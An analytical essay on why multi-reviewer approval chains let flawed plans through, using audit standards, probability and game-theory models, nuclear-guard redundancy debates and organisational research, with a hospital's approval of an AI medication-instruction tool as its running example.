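# Do multi-stage approval chains fail when reviewers check paperwork but not substance?

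## What an approval chain is for, and five ways a flawed plan gets through

An approval chain is a sequence of reviewers who must all sign off on a plan before it can go ahead. In one of the simplest kinds, used by banks, one employee enters a payment and a second must confirm it before the money leaves the account. Organisations use longer chains for riskier decisions. For instance, a company might hold back a new AI model until the team that tested it for dangerous abilities, the security team, the lawyers and a senior executive have all approved its release.

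A second signature makes fraud harder, because a thief needs an accomplice, and it establishes who answers for the decision afterwards. For risky plans, the main hope is that a later reviewer will catch an error that an earlier one missed. That works only if the later reviewer checks the thing that could be wrong. Suppose a clerk enters £90,000 for a £9,000 invoice, and the colleague who confirms the payment signs after checking that an invoice is attached, without comparing the amounts.

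### What a signatory vouches for

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) sets out three ways of signing a safety case report. The report summarises a military equipment project's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To "agree" the report is to accept that it "fairly represents the current situation", as far as the signatory knows. To "endorse" it is to assert that it meets the relevant policy, procedures and good practice. To "authorise" it is to assert that the project may issue it, and to accept responsibility.

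None of the three means that the analysis is correct. Agreement comes closest, but an engineer who knows the engines and nothing about the fuel pipes can honestly agree to a report whose flaw is in the fuel pipes. Endorsement concerns conformity with rules. The UK Ministry of Defence says authorisation means that the project followed due process and dealt with "all identified risks", so a project can be authorised despite a hazard that nobody identified.

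The procedure also demands more than this elsewhere. Before authorising a report, the project has to resolve the deficiencies its advisers raised. Throughout the system's life, people should also challenge the evidence and arguments "in an attempt to refute them", which is a good description of real reviewing. But no signature in the scheme certifies that anyone tried to refute them.

An older edition, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2007, since archived), has a flowchart that shows the division of labour more clearly. Stakeholders and specialists review the report against their own knowledge, an Independent Safety Auditor reviews whether the project followed the process, and a safety authority reviews the report against policy. Only the Independent Safety Assessor's box includes reviewing the "reasonableness of results", and the rules for each domain determined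 whether a project needed the assessor's endorsement at all. A report could therefore collect several signatures even though most of the signatories had reviewed something other than the results.

Drug manufacturers have met the same problem. The US food and drug regulations in the eCFR's *Signature manifestations* require a signed electronic record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. They don't define "review". A reader of the trade journal BioPharm International wrote that an auditor had objected to the company's documents, which often listed up to ten reviewers by name and title, with no description of what each one was responsible for reviewing.

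### Checking the form and checking the substance

A form-only review checks that the required documents are present and complete, but not that their contents are correct. A substantive review tests the plan's claims, for example by reading the analysis, redoing part of it or looking for counter-evidence. The clerk who looked for an attached invoice did a form-only review. Comparing the two amounts would have made the review substantive and taken perhaps ten seconds longer.

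Form-only review is useful as a first stage, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses it this way for many medical devices. Under its *Refuse to Accept Policy for 510(k)s* (2022), staff check that a manufacturer's submission meets a minimum threshold before accepting it for substantive review, so specialists don't have to work on files with half the data missing. The danger arises when every reviewer in a chain checks only the form and assumes that a colleague is checking the substance.

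To identify where such a chain goes wrong, auditors assess the design, implementation and operating effectiveness of its controls separately. A control is any arrangement meant to prevent or catch errors. Under *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, a design is deficient if a necessary control is missing, or if the control would fail to achieve its aim even when people carried it out exactly as intended. Implementation means that the control exists and the organisation has put it into operation. Operating effectiveness depends on whether people applied the control when they should have over a given period, how consistently they did so, and whether they had the competence and authority for it.

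Distinguishing design, implementation and operation separates approval faults that look alike from outside. Suppose a company's approval form has a single box, "safety test report attached". A reviewer who ticks it truthfully has operated the control correctly, and the fault lies in the design. If the company wrote the step into its policy but never built it into the release process, the control was never implemented. If the instructions tell reviewers to rerun a sample of the tests and they tick the box without doing so, the design may be fine but the operation has failed, and this is the only one of the three faults that more conscientious reviewers would fix.

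An outsider cannot tell from a signature which of these happened. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US listed companies, states in *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013) that verifying that someone signed off a review gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. In the 2010 inspections of eight US audit firms, the board's staff found that in 46 of 309 audits (15 per cent) the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on the client's internal controls, and weak testing of managers' reviews was among the recurring faults. In 39 of the 46, the firm also lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on the accounts. One reason the two go together is that auditors often check the figures less when they rely on a client's controls, so misplaced trust in the controls can weaken the audit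 of the accounts too.

Lawyers now make the same argument about AI. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis website, argues that the sentence "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review" specifies little. The reviewer may have several hundred items to clear before the end of the day, or may see only a result and a confidence score. The commentary distinguishes the control stated in the policy from the mechanism that makes it work and from the evidence that it worked in a given case.

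### Five routes for a flawed plan

Form-only review is just one way a flawed plan can go ahead, and people looking back at a failure can easily blame it when the cause was something else. An invented case shows the differences. A hospital wants an AI system to draft medication instructions for patients going home. Three people have to sign: the head of pharmacy, the clinical safety officer and the IT director. The supplier's test report lists 4 wrong doses in 400 cases, a rate the hospital is willing to accept. According to an appendix, all 400 patients had healthy kidneys. Many drugs need a lower dose when the kidneys are failing, so the test left out a group of patients for whom a wrong dose is especially dangerous.

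**Form-only review.** The three signatories see that the file contains a test report, a privacy assessment and a training plan, and they sign without opening the appendix.

**Missed flaw.** The safety officer reads the appendix, recounts the errors and asks the supplier how each one happened. She examines the substance but does not notice that kidney patients are missing, so the flaw gets through. Telling her to read more carefully might not help much, whereas a kidney specialist would probably have seen the gap at once.

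**Override.** The safety officer does see the gap and reports it in writing. The hospital's chief executive launches the system anyway because the contract for the old one ends on Friday. The review succeeded, but the decision went against it. An override can be legitimate. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case and leaves the decision on use to the person responsible for operating the system. But it requires anyone who rejects independent advice to justify that with evidence, and it calls for a more senior endorsement when a project repeatedly discounts the same safety advice.

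**Bypass.** A ward starts using the system as a "trial" before the file has reached any of the three reviewers. Nobody overruled a reviewer, because none had been involved. The Mondaq commentary describes a corporate version, in which a committee has formal authority over high-risk AI but learns of a deployment only afterwards.

**Change after approval.** This time the safety officer finds the gap, and the hospital approves the system for every ward except the kidney ward. Four months later the kidney ward gets access through a routine IT request, so the three signatures on file are for an arrangement that no longer exists.

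Approvals of AI systems seem particularly exposed to this last route, because a supplier can alter the product without the customer doing anything. Erpenbach (2026), in *Board Oversight of AI*, describes a firm that adopts a tool to summarise documents and later uses it to rank them. She also describes a provider's routine update that changes how a system behaves while the firm's records still refer to the original authorisation. She gives no count of how often this happens, so her article shows only that it can. She proposes checking periodically that the system still plays the role that the reviewers approved. The UK Ministry of Defence already has a similar practice for military equipment. Its list of changes that should prompt a revision of the safety case includes a new role for the equipment and use beyond its original design intent.

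The repairs differ from route to route. Training the reviewers does nothing about a chief executive who overrules them, and a fourth signature will not stop a ward that never asked for the first three. An organisation therefore needs records from which it can tell the routes apart. In the hospital's case they would look like this:

| Route | What reviewers were sent | What they opened | What they asked | What they changed |
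|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form-only review | The full file | The approval form, not the appendix | Nothing about the test | Nothing |
| Missed flaw | The full file | The report and the appendix | How the four errors arose | Nothing that touches kidney patients |
| Override | The full file | The report and the appendix | Why the test had no kidney patients | Nothing; the launch order is later than the written objection |
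| Bypass | Nothing before first use | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing; first use is earlier than any signature |
| Change after approval | The full file for the original use | The report and the appendix | Whether the kidney ward would have access | They added a restriction; no new file exists for its removal |

Form-only review and a missed flaw are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both end with a full set of signatures and no objection. Logs help somewhat, but a reviewer can open an appendix without reading it. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control, ranks ways of gathering this sort of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and redoing the check oneself. In the PCAOB's example of the last method, a branch accountant compares each month's expenses with the forecast. The auditor repeats the comparison with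 the same figures and sees whether the accountant picked out the differences that deserved attention. For the hospital, this would mean giving the file to a new reviewer and comparing their questions with those the original reviewers asked.

Few organisations publish records of this kind, so most of what outsiders know about approval chains comes from other sources, each of which is useful for only some questions. Official inquiries, such as the one into the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, can reconstruct who read what in great detail. But they start from known failures, and nobody can work out a failure rate from them without also counting the plans that the same reviewers stopped and the flawed ones that got through and did no harm. Tests with planted flaws (errors put into a submission on purpose) do give a rate, because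 the tester knows what there was to find. However, they measure detection only under the conditions of the test, and a low score alone doesn't show why reviewers missed the error. Field experiments are the best way to find causes. Researchers change one condition for a randomly chosen group of working reviewers and compare them with the rest, but this requires many similar decisions, and the riskiest approvals are rare. A record with no known errors is weaker evidence than any of these, and the PCAOB does not let auditors conclude from it that a control works.

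## Probability models: when another reviewer helps and when it does not

The case for a longer approval chain is that each added reviewer reduces the chance of a flaw getting through. If each reviewer independently catches a given flaw with probability d, and a single objection stops the plan, the flaw gets past all n reviewers with probability (1 − d)^n. Four reviewers who each catch only half of all flaws (d = 0.5) would together let 6.25 per cent through.

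Engineers calculate the reliability of backup equipment the same way. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a paper on backups in aviation, gives the example of a part with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. If two such parts fail independently, the chance that both fail in that period is 1 in 100 million. No laboratory could run enough tests to demonstrate a figure that low, so engineers rely on the multiplication to prove it, and therefore on the assumption of independence.

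A longer chain also stops more good plans. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one of several decision-makers can approve it. A hierarchy, such as an approval chain, accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones.

Suppose one plan in ten is flawed, and each reviewer independently catches half the flawed plans but also rejects one good plan in ten by mistake. Four reviewers then pass only 66 per cent of the good plans (0.9^4). For every thousand plans submitted, going from three reviewers to four stops about 6 more flawed plans and 66 more good ones. The fourth reviewer is worth having only if letting a flawed plan through does more than about ten times the harm of losing a good one. For a fifth reviewer the ratio is about nineteen. So even when reviewers are independent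 and competent, adding more eventually does more harm than good. Sah and Stiglitz's later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), works out the best number of evaluators by weighing these two errors against each other and against the cost of the evaluations.

### When nobody examines the substance

If every reviewer does a form-only review and the forms are complete, none of them can catch the flaw. Then d = 0, and the probability that the flawed plan passes all n reviewers is (1 − 0)^n = 1 for any n. Each reviewer can still delay a good plan over a missing attachment.

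When some reviewers check only the paperwork, n should count only those who examine the substance. If one of four signatories does so and catches half the flaws, the chain lets through 50 per cent of them, whereas counting all four would give an estimate of 6.25 per cent.

Many real chains are probably somewhere in between. Sometimes the reviewers examine the plan, and sometimes nobody does, for a reason that affects them all at once. The three signatories at the hospital might all rely on a one-page summary that leaves out the appendix, or a launch date might leave none of them time to read it. This is a common-cause failure: several checks fail together because they depend on the same thing. If it happens with probability c, and the reviewers are otherwise independent, the flaw passes with probability

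c + (1 − c)(1 − d)^n.

With c = 0.6 and d = 0.5, one reviewer lets through 80 per cent of flaws, four let through 62.5 per cent and ten let through about 60 per cent. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays at c, so extra reviewers cannot bring the share of missed flaws below c.

The value 0.6 is only an illustration, but engineers are familiar with the floor. Jones (2025) reports in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation, that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. Suppose a pump fails 1 per cent of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that would also stop a backup pump. Two pumps will then fail together about 0.11 per cent of the time, roughly ten times the 0.01 per cent expected if their failures were independent. A third pump reduces this only to 0.10 per cent. Jones concludes that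 adding more than two or three identical units usually achieves little where common causes are significant. Reviewers in an approval chain often share a deadline, a boss and a file, so I see little reason to expect them to be more independent than pumps.

In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and all four engines stopped. Downer recounts that the industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a quadruple engine failure as an instrument fault. People can also be the common cause. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff checked all three engines and refitted the oil lines on each without the O-rings that prevent leaks.

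An organisation in this position gains more from reducing c than from adding signatures. Two reviewers with c = 0.3 let through 47.5 per cent of flaws, a smaller share than ten reviewers with c = 0.6. The organisation might reduce c by giving reviewers the full test report as well as the summary, or by moving the launch date.

Ignoring the common cause also makes the approvals look more reassuring than they are. Suppose again that one plan in ten is flawed and, for simplicity, that reviewers never reject a good one. After four independent approvals, the chance that the plan is flawed falls from 10 per cent to 0.7 per cent. If c is 0.6, it falls only to 6.5 per cent.

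Reviewers can also miss the same flaws when all of them read carefully, because some flaws are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of catching an easy flaw and a 10 per cent chance of catching a hard one, and half of all flaws are hard. Each reviewer still catches half of all flaws on average. But four reviewers now let through 33 per cent of flaws, nearly all of them hard, rather than the 6.25 per cent they would let through if every flaw were equally hard to catch. Downer gives a similar example, in which a 20-pound swan will stress any aircraft engine built to cope with birds under 4 pounds, whatever its design.

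Overrides also set a minimum for the share of flawed plans that go ahead. Suppose four independent reviewers, each with d = 0.5, catch 93.75 per cent of flawed plans, and the chief executive launches one in five of those anyway. The share of flawed plans that go ahead rises from 6.25 to 25 per cent, and even with perfect reviewers it would be 20 per cent.

### When each reviewer can leave the work to the others

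In all these calculations d is a fixed number. Real reviewers decide how hard to look, and their decision may depend on how many colleagues are also signing. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Diekmann (1985) analysed a game of this kind, in which one person's effort is enough to benefit the whole group, everyone would prefer somebody else to make it, and everyone loses if nobody does. He connected it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968 in their work on bystanders in emergencies.

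In a game model of an approval chain, each of n reviewers decides, without knowing what the others do, whether to examine the plan or sign without examining it. Examining takes effort k and always finds the flaw if there is one. If nobody examines, each reviewer expects to lose L, the harm an undetected flaw would do to them multiplied by the chance that the plan is flawed. For example, if examining takes one hour, a missed flaw would cause each reviewer the equivalent of 50 hours of trouble, and one plan in ten is flawed, then k = 1, L = 5 and k/L = 0.2.

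A lone reviewer always examines, because one hour is less than five. With two or more reviewers, the best choice depends on what the others do. A reviewer who is sure that a colleague will examine should skip, and one who is sure that nobody else will should examine. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. For interchangeable reviewers, the natural equilibrium is one in which each skips with the same probability q.

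To find q, compare the two choices. Examining costs k for certain. Skipping costs L only if all n − 1 colleagues skip too, so its expected cost is L × q^(n−1). If one of these were cheaper, every reviewer would choose it and none would randomise, so in the symmetric equilibrium they must be equal:

k = L × q^(n−1), which gives q = (k/L)^(1/(n−1)).

The flaw gets through if all n reviewers skip. This happens with probability q^n, or

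(k/L)^(n/(n−1)).

With k/L = 0.2, the chance that nobody looks is 4 per cent for two reviewers, 8.9 per cent for three and 16.7 per cent for ten. It approaches k/L, here 20 per cent, as the chain grows. Each extra reviewer is another person who might look, but also makes all the others less likely to look, and the second effect is larger.

Adding reviewers doesn't benefit the reviewers either. In equilibrium, examining and skipping have the same expected cost, so each reviewer's expected cost is exactly k, the same as if they examined every time. Diekmann notes that this makes the equilibrium payoffs low.

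The table shows the chance that a flawed plan passes under each set of assumptions, with d = 0.5 wherever detection is imperfect. The volunteer's dilemma assumes that examination always works, so the useful comparison is down each column.

| Reviewers | Independent | Form-only | Common cause (c = 0.6) | Volunteer's dilemma (k/L = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 70% | 4% |
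| 3 | 12.5% | 100% | 65% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 100% | 62.5% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 100% | 60.0% | 16.7% |

The game can also lead every reviewer to check only the form. Suppose that after years of clean plans, the reviewers come to believe that only one plan in a hundred is flawed. L then falls from 5 hours to half an hour, which is less than the hour an examination takes, so even a lone reviewer would rather sign without examining the plan.

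In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested the game in a laboratory with groups of different sizes. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. The theory's more surprising prediction, that larger groups end up with no volunteer more often, has not held up well in experiments. So I would take seriously the risk that each reviewer makes less effort when there are more of them, but treat ten reviewers doing worse than two as something that can happen under particular conditions.

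### Changing the assumptions

**Simultaneous choice.** Reviewers in an approval chain act in sequence, but this matters only if a later reviewer can tell what the earlier ones did. If she can, the last reviewer will examine the plan when nobody else has, because she is then in the position of a lone reviewer. Her colleagues can foresee this and leave the job to her, but somebody always examines the plan. If she can see only signatures, she has to guess whether anyone has examined it, much as if everyone had chosen at once.

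Weesie (1994) studied both situations in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*. When people can watch each other, they have to decide how long to wait for someone else to go first, while the delay harms them all. A request can sit in several people's inboxes for weeks for the same reason.

Diekmann (1993) later dropped the assumption that everyone has the same amount at stake. Suppose examining takes one hour, and a missed flaw would lose the safety officer an expected 10 hours but the IT director only 2. Oddly, in the equilibrium where both randomise, the safety officer skips half the time and the IT director only a tenth of the time, because each person's skipping rate has to keep the other indifferent between examining and skipping. I doubt that anybody behaves like this. Another equilibrium, in which the safety officer always examines and the IT director never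 does, seems much more natural if both know who has more to lose.

Equilibria of that kind also exist when the stakes are equal. There are n of them, one for each reviewer who might do all the examining, and Diekmann notes that groups usually cannot reach them without coordination. Coordination is easy inside an organisation, because a manager can write one reviewer's name next to a task such as "check which patients the test left out". But this only restores the protection of a single reviewer, so if that reviewer catches half the flaws, the other half still get through.

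**Sharing the work.** Weesie and Franzen, who mention a committee member's decision to veto as an example of the volunteer's dilemma, modeled what happens when volunteers split the work instead of each doing all of it. Their model predicts more volunteering, but each person is still less likely to volunteer in a larger group, and larger groups are still less likely to get the job done. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, looked at a version in which several people may offer but only one has to do the job. The chance that nobody acts still grows with the size of the group.

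Making the examination itself quicker helps more. If a well-organised file cuts an hour's work to fifteen minutes, k/L falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the chance that none of ten reviewers examines the plan falls from 16.7 to 3.6 per cent.

Assuming perfect detection ignores that real examinations vary in thoroughness. In the model in Cheng's *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005), each team member chooses how thorough to be, more thoroughness costs more, and everyone suffers a penalty if all of them miss the error. Adding a member always makes the others less thorough, and failures become rarer only if the elasticity of the marginal cost of monitoring, with respect to a member's chance of missing the error, is greater than 1.

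Cheng's equations imply that the effect of adding reviewers depends on how much effort it takes a reviewer to halve their chance of missing a flaw, and then to halve it again. If every halving takes the same effort, extra reviewers make no difference, because reviewers slacken just enough to cancel the benefit of the extra checks. If each halving takes more effort than the one before, extra reviewers help. If each takes less, perhaps because most of the work is in understanding the system, extra reviewers do harm.

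Even in the favourable case the gain may be modest. Suppose that halving the chance of missing a flaw takes an hour the first time, two hours the second and four the third, and that each reviewer would lose an average of 10 hours to a missed flaw. A lone reviewer spends a little over two hours on the plan and misses 32 per cent of flaws. Four reviewers spend about 35 minutes each, which is only about ten minutes more in total, and together miss 16 per cent. If all four had worked as hard as the lone reviewer, they would have missed 1 per cent.

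So far the reviewers have been interchangeable, but hospital signatories have different specialities. The head of pharmacy might have a 10 per cent chance of noticing the missing kidney patients, the IT director none, and a kidney specialist 90 per cent. The flaw gets past all three with probability 0.9 × 1 × 0.1, or 9 per cent. Three heads of pharmacy would miss it 73 per cent of the time. Specialists also have less reason to free-ride, provided they know that nobody else can do their part. But each kind of flaw now has only one real reviewer. If the kidney specialist does a form-only review, the chance of missing the flaw rises from 9 to 90 per cent, although the form still has all three signatures.

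In the volunteer's dilemma, a reviewer who skips the check suffers only if everyone else skips it too. An organisation can change this by holding each reviewer responsible for their own misses, including those a colleague catches. Each reviewer then weighs the effort of checking, k, against a personal loss that does not depend on the number of reviewers, n, so the reason for free-riding disappears. To the extent that the reviewers' checks are independent, the chance that all of them miss an error is again the product of their individual miss rates. This works only if someone can tell who missed what. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports an experiment in which people who shared a monitoring task found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, but not when they expected individual feedback.

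### More guards at nuclear plants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the facilities less secure in three ways. The first is common-mode error, also called common-cause failure, where an extra guard might secretly be working for the attackers. The second is social shirking, where guards relax because they expect others to do the job. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel safer take more risks.

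Downer uses an invented, very unreliable aircraft to show how a backup can itself be a danger. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane, and the plane can fly on one engine. The chance of disaster is about 2.8 per cent with two engines and 3.9 per cent with four. The extra engines almost eliminate the risk of losing all power, but they double the number of engines that can explode. Reviewers are less dangerous than these engines, but one who insists on a late change can introduce a flaw that earlier signatories never saw.

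Shirking is the same free-riding as in the volunteer's dilemma. None of the earlier formulas includes the harm from overcompensation. If a fourth reviewer halves the share of flawed plans that get through, but the team writing the plans relies on that reviewer and submits twice as many flawed ones, the same number get through as before.

*Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) discusses a case very close to form-only review. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the first pilot's identification independently. He could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters, which was true. Each pilot assumed the other had identified the helicopters correctly.

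Sagan's critics mostly accepted that these things can happen but disputed how much they matter. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reran the shirking argument with different numbers. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force's overall effectiveness peaks at 84 per cent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. The force then reaches about 92 per cent with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a factor of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100 per cent and stays there to the end of his graph.

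Bunn thought the second kind of model more plausible, since many facilities employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't believe that the sixth makes the rest useless. He added that having more guards can make each one more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. Similarly, a reviewer who would not object alone might do so with a colleague's support. But Bunn's main conclusion was that nobody had the data to say which curve was right, and he proposed getting it from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. I find this persuasive, and it applies to approval chains as well. Whether a fifth signature helps depends on the shape of the curve, which has to be measured.

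Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. Common-mode error made security fall as guards were added, and shirking wasted effort and made that problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not make security fall as guards were added, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode error. The simulation used assumed relationships rather than field data, so it shows that these mechanisms could make extra guards reduce security but provides little evidence of how often they do.

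Other replies were blunter. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought the concept had little relevance to the problem. As Ghaffarzadegan explains the objection, a second guard is not really a backup for the first if neither can be relied on to do the job alone. Likewise, a lawyer's signature on a dosing test is not really a backup for another reviewer's, because the lawyer cannot be relied on to assess the test alone.

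Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, take what seems to me the most sensible position. Redundant components are rarely independent, so they reduce the chance of failure by less than multiplying their separate failure probabilities would suggest, but adding one generally still helps. How much it helps depends on how independent the new component is, which is partly a matter of design. Airlines that want to fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine, so that one person's mistake cannot stop both. Downer reports that in experiments, backups built to different designs were safer than identical ones, though not as safe as fully independent backups would have been.

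## Organisational research: why reviewers settle for paperwork

Free-riding can explain why a reviewer might leave the work to colleagues, but not why someone who signs alone checks only the paperwork. Research on organisations offers several other explanations. They call for different remedies, so it helps to know what evidence would count against each.

### Procedures that exist to be seen

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many procedures because laws, professions and public opinion expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Having the expected procedures makes an organisation look properly run to funders, customers and courts. For example, a No Smoking sign helps protect a company from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces the ban. A safety review board could give similar protection to a company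 that ignores the board's advice.

Meyer and Rowan thought organisations often found it difficult to make their formal procedures work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different sources conflict. Close inspection would put these problems on record, so organisations let their daily work diverge from their formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Inspection becomes a ceremony, and people assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees cooperate by accepting credentials at face value.

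In an approval chain, a reviewer who asks for the raw test data implies that the test team may have made a mistake, while checking that the test report is attached offends nobody. The people involved need not be cynical. Meyer and Rowan thought that such displays of good faith might even get the best work out of people. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations do better or worse overall.

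Meyer and Rowan expected ceremonial inspection mainly where results are difficult to judge, as in schools, research units and government agencies. Cars are different because buyers can inspect them. Safety approvals seem closer to schools, since their intended result is that accidents don't happen. Evidence that organisations with hard-to-judge results inspect their work as closely as car makers do would count against the theory. Meyer and Rowan offered examples and proposed studies, such as testing whether banks lend more to firms that attach econometric projections to their plans, but they did not measure how common decoupling is.

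In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Power (1999) traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability, and argued that audits often have unintended and harmful effects on the organisations they examine. According to the London School of Economics, where he taught, he found that organisations were introducing quantitative measures of performance to make themselves "auditable". This suggests why audits so often consist of checking paperwork. An auditor can confirm in a minute that a file contains a hazard analysis, but finding out whether the analysis is any good may take several days and an engineer. If auditors mostly check that the file contains an analysis, managers who want a clean audit will make sure that it does.

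In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, the anthropologists Shore and Wright (2026) describe how this reaches the top of an organisation. Central government makes an agency responsible for a service, then regulates the agency through indicators and rankings. The agency develops a senior management with incentives to attend to those indicators rather than to front-line work. A good test of whether auditors are the reason for form-only review would be to have them redo a sample of the analyses. If reviewers still checked only for attachments, the auditors were probably not the reason.

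### Signing for someone who knows more

A reviewer usually knows less about a plan than the team that wrote it. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model of what follows from this. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Their model has a superior and a subordinate, who can stand for a reviewer and a project team:

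1. There are several possible projects, which all look alike at first. Some are bad enough that neither side would choose one at random.
2. The team investigates, and with probability e it learns what every project would bring. The reviewer investigates separately and learns the same with probability E. Each side can raise its own probability by working harder.
3. If the team has learned something, it proposes the project it likes best.
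4. If the reviewer has learned something, she chooses her own favourite, which is worth B to her. Otherwise she can accept the team's proposal or do nothing.

On average the team's favourite is worth αB to the reviewer, where α is between 0 and 1 and is higher the more their interests agree. Doing nothing is worth zero, so an uninformed reviewer accepts the team's favourite. This gives the team real authority over the decision, even though the reviewer has the formal authority.

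The model also shows how much she gains by looking. If she is informed she gets B, and if she is not she expects eαB, so the gain is

B − eαB = (1 − αe)B.

Suppose her favourite project is worth £100,000 to her, the team is informed nine times out of ten, and α is 0.8. She can expect £72,000 without doing any work, so becoming informed is worth only another £28,000. If α is 0.5, becoming informed is worth £55,000. She therefore looks least closely at the work of able teams whose aims she shares. That is reasonable on average, but a bad plan from a trusted team will meet little resistance.

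Other conditions make rubber-stamping more likely. A superior with many subordinates finds out less about what each is doing. She has less reason to investigate a product that will soon be obsolete, because it earns nothing while she does so, and if she trusts the team enough she does not investigate at all. When her interests and the team's are far enough apart, the team does better by withholding information that would make her investigation easier.

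Aghion and Tirole argue that a firm can gain by keeping its managers too busy to interfere, because a team that expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good projects. In their model, the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded. But they contrast this with cases such as embezzlement and tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what the wrong action is and closer checking improves behaviour. A team tempted to leave an awkward test result out of the file is more like the tax evader, so the argument for busy managers applies poorly to safety review.

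The rubber-stamping result also assumes that the reviewer considers the team's favourite plan at least as good as no project, which may not hold when plans are risky. Suppose a sound plan is worth £10 million, a flawed one costs £50 million, and one plan in ten is flawed. Approving without checking is then worth £4 million on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50), so an uninformed reviewer will sign. If a flawed plan costs £200 million instead, approving without checking loses £11 million on average, and she should refuse.

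She does not have to refuse everything, however. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that an uninformed superior who fears a harmful project can withhold approval until the subordinate discloses information that rules out harm. This must be what they call hard information, which she can verify once she has seen it. A hospital reviewer could demand a count of the kidney patients in the test and check it against the data. If she cannot judge what the team sends her, she gets one more document and can confirm only that it arrived.

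If this theory is right, reviewers who know more about a plan should change or reject more plans than equally busy reviewers who know less. Finding no difference would count against the theory. Counting rejections can mislead, though, because teams may not submit plans they expect a strict reviewer to turn down. Aghion and Tirole warn about this self-censorship. They suggest also asking people who really decides and looking at whose interests the decisions serve.

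### What a reviewer gets blamed for

Anyone who opens the file can prove that a form is missing. Proving that a reviewer should have rejected an argument is much harder, because it requires showing that the argument was weak and that a competent person would have noticed at the time.

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly this could affect a reviewer's choices. Suppose a reviewer who lets a form go missing has a 90 per cent chance of a reprimand. One who doesn't read the analysis gets into trouble only if the plan is flawed (one in ten), the flaw does visible harm (one in five) and investigators can show that reading the analysis would have revealed it (one in two), a combined chance of 1 per cent. The punishment for not reading would have to be 90 times as severe to worry the reviewer equally. A reviewer who has one hour for the file and mainly wants to stay out of trouble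 will spend it on the forms.

This explanation has less published support than its popularity suggests. The closest support comes from Meyer and Rowan, who note that using accepted techniques helps an organisation avoid claims of negligence. They also describe managers who, after their plans fail, cite econometric analyses as proof that they decided prudently, although perhaps nobody read or believed the analyses. But those managers are defending their own plans, so applying the argument to people who review others' plans is an inference, though a plausible one.

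Blame could also lead reviewers to check the substance, because a reviewer who expects an inquiry like the one into the Nimrod has good reason to read the appendix. The effect depends on whether reviewers worry more about next month's audit or about an unlikely disaster. Disciplinary records would help to settle this. If organisations punished people for approving weak analyses about as reliably as for approving incomplete files, blame would not explain why reviewers focus on paperwork.

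### Too little time, too late, or in the applicant's pay

Some reviewers want to examine the substance but cannot, perhaps because they have too many files or do not know enough about the subject. These two problems look the same from outside, but an organisation can tell them apart by giving some reviewers more time. If they then find more flaws, they lacked time. If they find no more, but a specialist finds the flaws within the original time, the organisation needs different reviewers. If neither change helps, the cause is something else.

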